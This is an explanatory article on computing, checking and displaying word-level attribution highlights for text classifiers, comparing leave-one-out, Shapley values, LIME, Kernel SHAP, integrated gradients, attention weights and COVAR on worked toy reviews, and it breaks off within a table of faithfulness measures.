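# Word-level explanations for text classifiers: computing, checking and showing highlighted words to lay users

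## Text classifiers, word scores and what highlights are for

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that identify a document's language or decide whether a film review is favourable. Most are built with supervised machine learning, in which people label a collection of texts and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those labels. The finished classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, say 65 per cent positive and 35 per cent negative, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

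A prediction alone gives the person who receives it little basis for judging it. The most common remedy for text is to colour the words that contributed most to the prediction. Word-level attribution is a method that gives each word of a text a number for its part in the classifier's output on that text. A highlight displays those numbers by colouring or marking the words. Developers use highlights to debug their own models, but it is less clear what highlights do for lay users, meaning people who use or judge a classifier's output without training in machine learning. Lay users include people choosing a kettle online, as well as safety inspectors who read accident reports all day and know the subject very well.

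### From weights to coloured words

The easiest classifier to explain is a logistic regression over a bag of words, which is a list of how often each word occurs in the text, regardless of order. The classifier has a weight for every word in its vocabulary or, when there are several classes, for every pairing of word and class (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*). A positive weight makes the word evidence for the class, and a negative weight makes it evidence against. To score a text, the classifier multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias, which is the same for every text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

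A trained classifier might score the one-line review "A dull plot, but superb acting" using the following invented weights for the class "positive", with a bias of +0.1 and a weight of zero for every other word.

| Word | Count | Weight | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| plot | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| superb | 1 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| acting | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The scores add up to 0.5, and the bias brings the total to 0.6. This total is the log-odds of the positive class, also called the logit. If p is the probability that the review is positive, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Solving for p gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. This is above one half, so the classifier labels the review positive.

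In this model the word scores are exact. Removing "superb" lowers the log-odds by 2.4, whatever else the review contains. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used logistic regression as a benchmark for explanation methods because each word's contribution can be calculated exactly. The change in probability, however, depends on the rest of the review, so a word's score means little unless the reader knows which scale it is on. Removing "superb" from the toy review lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.14, but adding it to a glowing review with log-odds of 3 raises the probability only from 0.95 to just under 1.

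A designer makes highlights by mapping the scores to colours, for instance green for positive and red for negative, with stronger colour for larger scores. "Superb" comes out deep green, "dull" a fairly strong red, and the other two words hardly tinted. The designer also chooses which evidence to show. A display that marks only the evidence for the predicted class would colour "superb" and leave "dull" plain, so the reader would not see how close the decision was.

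Highlights also can't show features that aren't words. Jurafsky and Martin classify a review of 66 words and punctuation marks using six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words and the logarithm of the text's length. The classifier gives log-odds of 0.83 for "positive", which is a probability of 0.70. The length feature contributes about 2.9 to the log-odds. Without it, they would be about −2.1 and the prediction would be negative, but a reader couldn't discover this from highlights on words like "great" or "nice".

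### Why neural networks offer no such weights

A bag-of-words model treats "superb" and "not superb" almost alike, which is one reason developers turned to models that take context into account. Those models are harder to interpret. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked so that each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs.

Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, describe a system for coding highway construction accident reports that is small enough to follow. A pretrained model first turns the whole report into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text. A small network then combines those numbers into 256 intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero, and uses the rest to compute a probability for each possible accident code. Every weight in the small network applies to a position in the list or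 to an intermediate value, so no weight applies to a word such as "burns" or "ladder". A single word can shift many of the 768 numbers, and how it shifts them depends on the words around it.

Large language models are far bigger still. According to lecture slides from Stanford University (2025), current models have billions of neurons, so "we can't just stare at model weights" to find out how a model made a prediction. Word scores for such a model are therefore estimates, and someone has to choose how to compute them, for example by deleting words and measuring how the prediction changes, or by fitting a simple model to the large model's behaviour on texts similar to the one being explained. Language models also work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, so a designer has to combine the fragments' scores before colouring a word.

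A score per word also leaves out how pairs of words jointly affect a prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which a name matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Colouring the name in each place does not show readers that the match mattered.

### One prediction or the whole model

The scores in the table explain one prediction. Nguyen calls this a local explanation and contrasts it with global approaches, which describe a model as a whole. For logistic regression, the full list of weights is a global description, but few people would learn much from reading weights for thousands of words. For a neural network, a developer can train a more readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it, but the resulting description is inaccurate wherever the two models behave differently.

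A classifier in Shen's *From prediction to explanation* (2024) illustrates the difference. Shen built it from 101,338 negative restaurant reviews on the Chinese site Dianping to identify influential reviews, defined as those with more than three "helpful" votes. For the model as a whole, text length and the number of images were among the features that most clearly separated influential reviews from the rest. That might interest a researcher, but a restaurant manager answering one angry customer needs to know what in that review affected the prediction. For this purpose, Shen used LIME, which scores the words of a single text using a simple local model.

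Lay users may well take an explanation of one prediction as an explanation of the whole model. Someone who sees "dull" in red will expect it to count against the next film too. That inference is safe with logistic regression, because the word's weight is −1.8 in every review. In a neural network, the same word can count against "positive" in one review and for it in another, as in "never dull".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

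Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking faithfulness therefore requires testing the model itself.

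Jacovi and Goldberg also invented a highlighting system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. On the toy review, if the classifier correctly predicts "positive", the marks might fall on "superb" and "acting". Most readers would accept those words as a sensible reason for the label, even though the system picked them at random. People would also make better decisions with this system than without it, because marked punctuation would indicate a wrong prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme, but their argument requires only some correlation between how good the marks look and how often the model is right. Any such correlation will improve users' performance, so better performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

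A highlight can also look wrong and still be informative. Nguyen prints a review of a Steve Martin comedy that calls him one of the funniest men alive but says none of it shows in this film. The classifier labelled the review positive, and the explanation method marked "funniest" and "hilarious" among the reasons. These words are poor grounds for calling the review positive, but if the highlights are faithful, they show how the classifier went wrong, which is what a user would want to know.

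Faithfulness comes in degrees, since any short list of words simplifies what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask when an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, and the stakes vary with that purpose. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) likewise argues, for explanations from large language models, that developers should choose between the two properties based on the application.

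### Four uses, and what would count as success

Lay users can use highlights for four purposes. Sun names three that researchers have used to evaluate explanations: predicting a model's behaviour, accepting or rejecting its recommendations appropriately, and making better decisions with its help. *Interpreting NLP Models* (2025), a university lecture, adds debugging, which for a lay user means correcting the model. These purposes require different measurements, and a highlight that does well on one may do badly on another.

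In the simplest case, a person labels texts using the highlighted words as a reading aid. A cataloguer sorting a thousand book reviews can look at the highlighted words first and read further only where they leave doubt. The highlights are successful if people label more texts correctly, or the same number in less time, than similar people do without them. Correctness has to be judged against the true labels, because people who merely copy the model faster also copy its mistakes.

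Accepting or rejecting a finished prediction is a different task. A user succeeds by following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Highlights that make people agree with the model more often, whether or not it is right, therefore also increase over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. The ambitious goal is complementary performance, where the person and model together are more accurate than either alone.

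Researchers can also ask people to predict the model's output from the text and its highlights. How well people do this is called simulatability. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, someone who understood the toy classifier would predict "positive" for the review "Not superb". Nguyen ran such a test with crowdworkers and included examples of wrong model predictions in the instructions so that nobody would mistake the task for ordinary labelling.

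A user can begin to correct a classifier after seeing that it relies on a word that ought not to matter. The toy classifier gives "plot" a negative weight, perhaps because reviewers in the training data mostly mentioned the plot to complain about it. If a user objected and the weight were set to zero, the probability for the toy review would rise from 0.65 to 0.71. The correction has worked if the classifier then makes fewer errors on reviews the user never saw, but the rise alone doesn't show this.

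These uses depend on faithfulness to different degrees. Highlights can help people label texts even if they have little to do with the model, as long as they fall on informative words. Correcting the model requires faithful highlights, because striking out a word the model never relied on achieves nothing. Predicting the model's output also requires them whenever the model departs from common sense. The risk is probably greatest when users accept or reject predictions, because a plausible but unfaithful highlight can make a wrong prediction look well founded.

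### Who reads highlights now

The accident-report system is a workplace example of the accept-or-reject case. Smetana and colleagues trained it on a database of 102,922 American injury reports already labelled with official codes for the event, the source of the injury, its nature and the part of the body. On reports held back for testing, the system's first choice was right for 84 per cent of body parts but only 69 per cent of sources, which have 79 possible codes. The correct source was among the top three choices in 88 per cent of cases, so the researchers recommend showing three candidates and letting the user choose.

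To explain a code, the system removes each word of the report in turn and records how far the code's probability drops. It then highlights the words with the largest drops, using a separate colour for each of the four codes. In the published example, "natural gas line" and "explosion" support the source, "third-degree" and "burns" the nature of the injury, and "face", "arm" and "hand" the part of the body. The highlights are meant for a reviewer, who can see the text behind a code before confirming it. Smetana and colleagues take the example as a sign that the networks respond to the meaning of a report rather than to a shared verbal shortcut. One example is weak evidence for that, and it is persuasive largely because a person would have picked the same words. Examples from reports on which the system fails would be more informative. In a sample of 100 fatal accidents from another database,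 the system predicted an amputation 39 times, although the researchers had labelled none of the accidents as involving one. Safety professionals have not yet tried the prototype in the field.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied explanations for a classifier that detects fake product reviews. They describe its users as everyday customers without technical expertise who decide under time pressure, and they had 166 online shoppers compare word highlights with explanations in sentences. They doubt that highlights suit this task because genuine and fake product reviews draw on much the same vocabulary, whereas favourable film reviews contain words that unfavourable ones mostly lack. Shoppers judge a review by its detail, its coherence and the writer's apparent motive. The highlighted words tend instead to reflect statistical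 regularities that mean nothing to them, so even a perfectly faithful highlight may be of little use.

Some recent systems compute word scores but don't show them to anyone. In Sun's work on automated fact-checking, the system uses the scores to pick out pairs of phrases, one in the claim and one in the evidence, that agree or conflict. A language model uses these pairs as cues to write a few sentences for the fact-checker on why the verdict is uncertain.

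## Computing a score for each word

Two attribution methods can give opposite answers on whether a word counts for or against a class, even for the same text and classifier. Suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of "positive" for the review "not good but moving" by adding −0.5 for "not", +2 for "good" and +1 for "moving". It adds a further −3 when "not" and "good" occur together. "But" has no effect, and an empty text scores 0. Keeping or deleting each of the three scored words gives eight versions of the review, with the following log-odds.

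| Scored words kept | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| good | +2 |
| moving | +1 |
| not, good | −1.5 |
| not, moving | +0.5 |
| good, moving | +3 |
| not, good, moving | −0.5 |

The full review scores −0.5, which is a probability of 0.38, so the classifier labels it negative.

### Weight times word value

In a linear classifier, a word's score is its weight multiplied by its value in the text. The value may be a plain count, but many classifiers use TF-IDF, which gives rare words higher values than common ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes a standard version that multiplies a word's count by log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 9,999 texts, this factor is 1 for a word that occurs in every text and 7.9 for a word that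 occurs in nine. The method then divides all the values in a text by the same number so that their squares add up to one.

These scores require almost no computation, but the developer needs the model's weights. With TF-IDF, a word's score also no longer equals the exact effect of deleting it, because the deletion changes the divisor shared by all the words and so changes the other words' values.

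This approach fails for the review "Not good but moving". The weights of "not", "good" and "moving" are −0.5, +2 and +1, which add up to +2.5, but the review scores −0.5. The −3 difference comes from "not" and "good" appearing together. A designer who wants one colour per word has to assign it to one of those two words, divide it between them, or leave it out.

### Leave-one-out deletion

Leave-one-out deletion doesn't require access to the classifier's weights. A word's score is the classifier's output on the full text minus its output on the text without that word, so scoring a text of M words takes M + 1 queries. The accident-report highlights described earlier show scores of this kind.

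Without "not", the review scores +3, so "not" gets −0.5 − 3 = −3.5. Without "good", it scores +0.5, so "good" gets −1. Without "moving", it scores −1.5, so "moving" gets +1. A highlight based on these numbers shows "good" in red. This is correct about the classifier, though it looks odd as a comment on the word, because deleting "good" from this review would raise the log-odds from −0.5 to +0.5 and change the label to positive.

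The three scores add up to −3.5 rather than −0.5 because deleting either word of the pair removes their joint effect, so both scores include it in full. The opposite happens when two words are redundant. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes a medical note with two warning signs, either of which is enough for a classifier to label the patient an emergency. Deleting one sign leaves the other in place, so both can get scores near zero even though the prediction depends on them.

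### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who produced it. For a text classifier, the players are the words, and the payoff is the output on the full text minus the output on the empty text. The calculation starts from the empty text, adds the words one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the output. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

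Three words can be added in six orders. In three of them, "good" is added before "not" and raises the log-odds by 2. In the other three, "good" is added after "not" and changes the log-odds by 2 − 3 = −1. Its average is +0.5, so "good" is now green. "Not" contributes −0.5 when it is added before "good" and −3.5 when it is added after, for an average of −2. "Moving" adds 1 in every order. The three values sum to −0.5, the log-odds of the full review.

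The usual formula groups together all orders in which the same words come before the word of interest. If f(S) is the output on a text that keeps only the words in the set S, the Shapley value of word i is the sum, over every set S of the other words, of

|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i added) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of words in S. For "good", the set S can be empty, or contain "not", or "moving", or both. The factors are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in log-odds are +2, −1, +2 and −1, which again gives +0.5.

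Both scores for "good" are correct. The word contributes +2 on its own and −3 jointly with "not". Leave-one-out assigns the full −3 to each word, which gives "good" a score of −1, while the Shapley value assigns half to each, which gives "good" +0.5. Leave-one-out is useful for finding out what deleting a word would do, and Shapley values are useful when the word scores need to add up to the text's total score. A lay user who sees "good" highlighted in red or green can't tell which method produced the colour.

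Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a mathematical reason for preferring Shapley values. They considered explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each word present, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: (1) the constant and the scores add up to the model's output; (2) a word missing from the text gets a score of zero; and (3) if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score does not fall. Leave-one-out scores lack the first property, as the total of −3.5 shows. This matters less if the display highlights the top three words without showing numbers, because users then have no scores to add up.

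*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, mentions another way to average, the Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other words the same weight. For "not good but moving", it gives the same scores as the Shapley value, because the joint effect involves only two words. When three words have an effect only together, the Shapley value assigns each word a third of that effect, the Banzhaf value a quarter, and leave-one-out all of it.

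The main drawback of exact Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. The formula uses the classifier's output for every subset of the words, so a text of M words requires 2^M outputs. That is eight for three words, just over a million for 20, and about 7 × 10^19 for a review of 66. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for a family of methods that estimate the values with less computation.

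A developer also has to decide what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average output given the features in S, and they approximate it by treating the features as independent of one another. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) uses Baseline Shapley, which gives an absent feature a fixed reference value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds a variant that draws the reference value at random from a distribution of inputs. Two tools that report "Shapley values" can therefore give different scores for the same word.

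In a linear model with independent features, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its count in the text and its average count. Suppose that "dull" has a weight of −1.8 and occurs on average 0.1 times per review. In a review without the word, "dull" then has a SHAP value of −1.8 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.18. Highlights can't show this value because there is no word to colour.

### LIME and Kernel SHAP

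LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a method for any classifier, since it needs only the outputs. Mardaoui and Garreau set out how the standard software handles text:

1. Draw the number of words to delete, with every number from one up to the count of distinct words equally likely. Choose that many words at random and delete every copy of each.
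2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record the probability of the class.
3. Give the shortened text a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 shortened texts. Then fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, so that errors on texts with large weights count for more.
5. Report the fitted coefficients as the word scores.

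Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words. Their procedure selects the K most useful words, then fits coefficients for those alone. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction by a random forest, a classifier made up of 1,000 decision trees in this case, took under three seconds on a laptop.

The weight in step 3 is exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d) for a text that has lost s of its d distinct words. The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default (the software writes it as 25). With this setting, the weight is 0.98 for a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

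The colour of "good" depends on how LIME weights the versions of the review. Suppose LIME fits its linear model to the log-odds of the eight versions. Adding "good" changes the log-odds by +2 if "not" is absent and by −1 if it is present, and the fitted score for "good" is a weighted average of these two changes. If all eight versions have equal weight, those with "not" make up half of the total weight, and "good" scores +0.5.

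If each removed word halves a version's weight, a version with "not" weighs twice as much as the same version without it, so the versions with "not" make up two thirds of the total weight. The score of "good" is then 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, and the word gets no colour. When only near-complete texts count, the score approaches −1.

| Each removed word multiplies the weight by | not | good | moving |
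|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions weigh the same) | −2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 1/2 | −2.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 1/10 | −3.23 | −0.73 | +1 |
| almost 0 | −3.5 | −1 | +1 |

The scores match the Shapley values when the weights are equal and the leave-one-out scores when the weights are extreme. The table assumes that each version is used once in the fit. The LIME software draws the number of deletions uniformly, so it doesn't produce all versions equally often, and its scores for this review would differ from those in the table.

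Mardaoui and Garreau found the same sensitivity in a real document, where the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

Their mathematical results for simple models are more encouraging. For a linear model with TF-IDF values, they showed that LIME's score for a word is roughly 1.36 times the word's weight times its value, so LIME ranks the words correctly. They derived this for very large bandwidths, but it agreed well with 100 runs at the default settings. They also tested a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave high scores to these three words and scores near zero to the rest. These results don't show that LIME's scores are meaningful for neural networks, where people most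 need them.

Long texts are also a problem, because even thousands of random deletions cover a tiny part of the possible versions. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, point out that few of those versions keep the prediction close to the original, so a simple linear model has little to learn from. They instead train one neural network on many texts to score words, along with a second that learns which words to keep when sampling. Training takes time, but the system can then score a new text without fitting a separate model to it.

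Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but uses different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if a version that keeps k of M words has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. The fit has to cover all the versions and must not penalize large coefficients. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both. If "but" counts as a fourth word of the review, versions with one or three words weigh 1/4 each and versions with two words weigh 1/8. Very short texts therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME almost ignores them. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's own weights as a heuristic choice that does not recover the Shapley values. The match in the table arises because the only joint effect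 in the example is between two words.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods use the network's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input value changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient a natural counterpart of a linear model's weight. Gradient times input is therefore the counterpart of weight times value.

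For the review, let n, g and m be the presence of "not", "good" and "moving", each on a scale from 0 to 1. The log-odds are −0.5n + 2g + m − 3ng. In the full review, where all three variables equal 1, the gradient is 2 − 3n = −1 for "good", −0.5 − 3g = −3.5 for "not" and 1 for "moving". These gradients equal the leave-one-out scores because the log-odds change linearly with each word's presence when the other words are held fixed, so the slope at 1 equals the total change from 0 to 1.

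Neural networks rarely behave so evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. A classifier's output can be similarly flat when it assigns its predicted class a probability close to 1, and gradients may then point to irrelevant features.

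Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at the end. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x. The score of input i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the numbers that represent each word are all zero. The method produces a score for each of those numbers, and adding them up gives the word's score.

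In the example, the baseline is the review with all words absent, and the path moves the three scored words from absent to present together as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for "good" is 2 − 3α, which falls from +2 to −1 and averages +0.5. The gradient for "not" is −0.5 − 3α, which averages −2, and the gradient for "moving" is always 1. These averages equal the words' Shapley values.

The two methods agree whenever the output is a sum of products of word presences, as it is here, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives half the credit to each input. Sundararajan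 and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies integrated gradients with the Aumann-Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing costs that vary continuously.

The scores from integrated gradients also sum to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, typically using 20 to 300 calls to the network. A developer can check whether that was enough by comparing the total of the scores with the difference in output. However, the points between the baseline and the input do not correspond to any text, so the method relies on the network's output for inputs unlike its training data, such as a review in which every word is 40 per cent present.

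### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention unit computes a weight for every token in the text. These weights are positive or zero and add up to one, and the unit uses them to mix information from the tokens. A developer can use the weight each word receives from the token used for the final prediction as that word's score.

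The network already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But a network has many attention units in each of many layers, and the developer has to pick one or average them. This choice can change the ranking of the words. Attention weights also have no sign. In "not good but moving", a network might give "not" a weight of 0.4 and "moving" 0.3. Colouring the words by these weights would show that both are important, but not that "not" makes the review more negative and "moving" makes it more positive.

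Unlike scores computed by deleting words, attention weights do not measure any change in the output, so a word can receive a large weight even if the information taken from it barely affects the later layers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) compares attention with methods applied after the prediction, such as LIME. Researchers disagree about whether attention counts as an explanation.

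### COVAR

COVAR computes word scores from many texts instead of one. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, took it from earlier work on linear models because it is simple, fast and widely applicable, and compared it with LIME in experiments with human labellers. It is an alternative to using a linear model's weights as importance scores, which assumes that words are uncorrelated across texts, though this is rarely true in real collections.

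The calculation has two parts. For each class k, COVAR first computes one number per vocabulary word from a collection of held-out texts:

a_k = Xᵀŷ_k

In this formula, X is a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, and ŷ_k lists the model's predictions for class k. A word's number for class k is the sum, over all texts, of the word's value in the text times the model's prediction for that class. To explain a particular text, COVAR multiplies each word's number for the predicted class by the word's value in that text.

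Suppose that "Monty" and "Python" always occur together, once each, and that a linear classifier gives "Python" a weight of +2 and "Monty" a weight of zero. Two reviews contain the pair, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for "positive". COVAR gives both words a score of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, because their columns in the table are identical. If the classifier uses plain counts, deleting "Python" lowers the log-odds by 2 but deleting "Monty" changes nothing, so leave-one-out and Shapley values would both give "Monty" a score of zero.

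COVAR's scores show which words go together with a prediction, whether or not the model uses them. This may be good enough for someone sorting reviews, since "Monty" and "Python" are equally reliable signs as long as they occur together, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the classifier computed.

A covariance measures how two quantities vary together around their averages, but the formula does not subtract the averages. If the word "film" occurs once in each of the four reviews, its score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.4, which is higher than the 1.7 for "Python". Its true covariance with the predictions is zero, because its presence doesn't distinguish the reviews. Schmidt and Biessmann removed common function words and used TF-IDF values, which reduces the problem. If the predictions are entered as probabilities, no score can be negative, so the method marks only evidence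 for the predicted class.

COVAR scores can't be computed from "Not good but moving" alone, because they depend on the rest of the collection. "Good" gets the same score in "not good" as in "very good". COVAR therefore cannot capture the interaction between "not" and "good", which the other methods score differently, but using a fixed score for each word also makes it fast. On a 2017 laptop, Schmidt and Biessmann needed 0.014 seconds per text for COVAR and 0.750 seconds for LIME with 2,500 samples.

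### Choices that change the scores

Every method requires a decision about what counts as a word. A language model might split "unfunny" into "un" and "funny". Suppose these fragments behave like "not" and "good" in the example. Leave-one-out gives them −3.5 and −1, a total of −4.5, but deleting the whole word changes the log-odds by only −1.5. The Shapley values of the fragments, −2 and +0.5, do add up to −1.5. With leave-one-out, it is therefore safer to delete whole words than to add up the scores of fragments. Delaunay compared scores for words with scores for fragments on language models that return class probabilities instead of text. In tests of how far the predictions depended on the top-scored units, the results differed by less than 0.03, so whole words were at most slightly worse in that case. Another decision is whether to score each copy of a repeated word separately. By default,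 LIME deletes all copies together, so a "not" that matters in one sentence gets the same colour as an irrelevant "not" in another.

Deleting a word can affect the prediction by leaving ungrammatical text. Without "good", for example, the review reads "not but moving". The alternative is to replace the word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. This keeps the other words in position, and some models are trained with such placeholders, but the models in Delaunay's study were not. On one of them, deleting the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.66 on average, against 0.20 for randomly chosen words. With placeholders, the figures were 0.58 and 0.30. Replacing random words lowered the probability more than deleting them did, which suggests that the placeholder itself affected the prediction. Deletion therefore seems the better choice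 for models trained without placeholders.

The scores also depend on whether they are computed from probabilities or log-odds. LIME normally uses probabilities, which barely change when a classifier is nearly certain, as with the glowing review earlier. On the probability scale, the Shapley values in "not good but moving" are −0.37, +0.05 and +0.19, so "good" would be almost colourless. Using log-odds takes no extra queries, since the software can convert each probability.

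LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP give slightly different scores each time they run, because each run randomly deletes different words. Words with similar scores can then swap ranks, and a highlight limited to three words may change between two visits to the same page. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty in LIME. Halving the random spread takes about four times as many samples. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores eventually converge, but the number of samples their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so the proof gives no practical guidance. A simple check is to run the method several times and see whether the top words stay the same. Fixing the random seed keeps the display stable but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

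The time added by more samples depends on the classifier. Delaunay's Kernel SHAP explanations used up to 512 versions of each text and took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models, which return probabilities directly. With a general language model, the same calculation took about 15 seconds when the software read the probability of a one-token answer, and 4 to 41 minutes when the model had to write out its answer each time.

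| Method | Work per text | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | One multiplication per word | Weights |
| Leave-one-out | M + 1 queries | Outputs |
| LIME | 5,000 queries by default | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Up to 2^M queries, usually a sample | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 calls | Gradients |
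| Attention weights | One forward pass | Attention weights |
| COVAR | One prediction and a lookup, after one pass over a collection | Outputs and word values |

Access to the model is often the first limit on the choice of method. Delaunay notes that commercial services do not give users the weights and gradients that integrated gradients requires, so those users are limited to methods that need only the model's outputs. The scores from these methods are much coarser if the service returns a label without a probability. For example, leave-one-out would give "moving" in "not good but moving" a score of zero, because deleting it leaves the label negative, whereas deleting "not" or "good" changes the label to positive.

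## Checking that the scores reflect the model

A neural network has no record of which words it relied on, so a developer has no correct answer to compare the highlights with. Logistic regression does provide one, because its weights give each word's contribution exactly. For other models, researchers use an observable proxy for the model's reasons, usually how the output changes when words are removed. Each test relies on an assumption about how models work, and if that assumption is wrong, a good explanation method can fail the test and a bad one can pass.

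### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions in the research up to 2020. One is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike. The "Monty Python" classifier is a counterexample. Of the two words, it uses only "Python", and a second classifier with their weights swapped would use only "Monty". The two classifiers agree on every review that contains both words or neither, but when both appear, a faithful method has to highlight "Python" for the first classifier and "Monty" for the second.

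Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar texts, so small edits should leave the explanation much the same. It is hard to tell which edits to a text are small, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning. The last assumption is that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Every test that deletes highlighted words relies on this assumption, although Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it. The phrase "not good but moving" violates it because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

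Researchers mostly used these assumptions to prove methods unfaithful by finding a case that violated one. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because any explanation simplifies the model and is therefore bound to diverge from it on some inputs. A single counterexample is thus little evidence of how a method does on ordinary texts. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, since it might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering. They also suggested grading it for particular groups of texts, or even single texts. They left the choice of measures to later work, but ruled out agreement with words that people have marked as evidence. People mark the words that ought to matter, while an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes.

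### Removing words and keeping words

The usual way to put a number on faithfulness comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the top-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the words matter, removing them should lower the probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should preserve the probability, so low sufficiency is good. A developer can apply both measures to any list of words, including one that a language model gives to explain its own answer.

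The classifier gives "not good but moving" a probability of 0.622 for "negative". Without "not", the probability falls to 0.047, so the comprehensiveness of "not" is 0.575. With only "not", the probability is still 0.622, so the sufficiency of "not" is 0. "Good" does worse on both measures.

| Words chosen | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.575 | 0 |
| good | 0.245 | 0.503 |
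| moving | −0.195 | 0.353 |
| not, good | 0.353 | −0.195 |
| not, moving | 0.503 | 0.245 |

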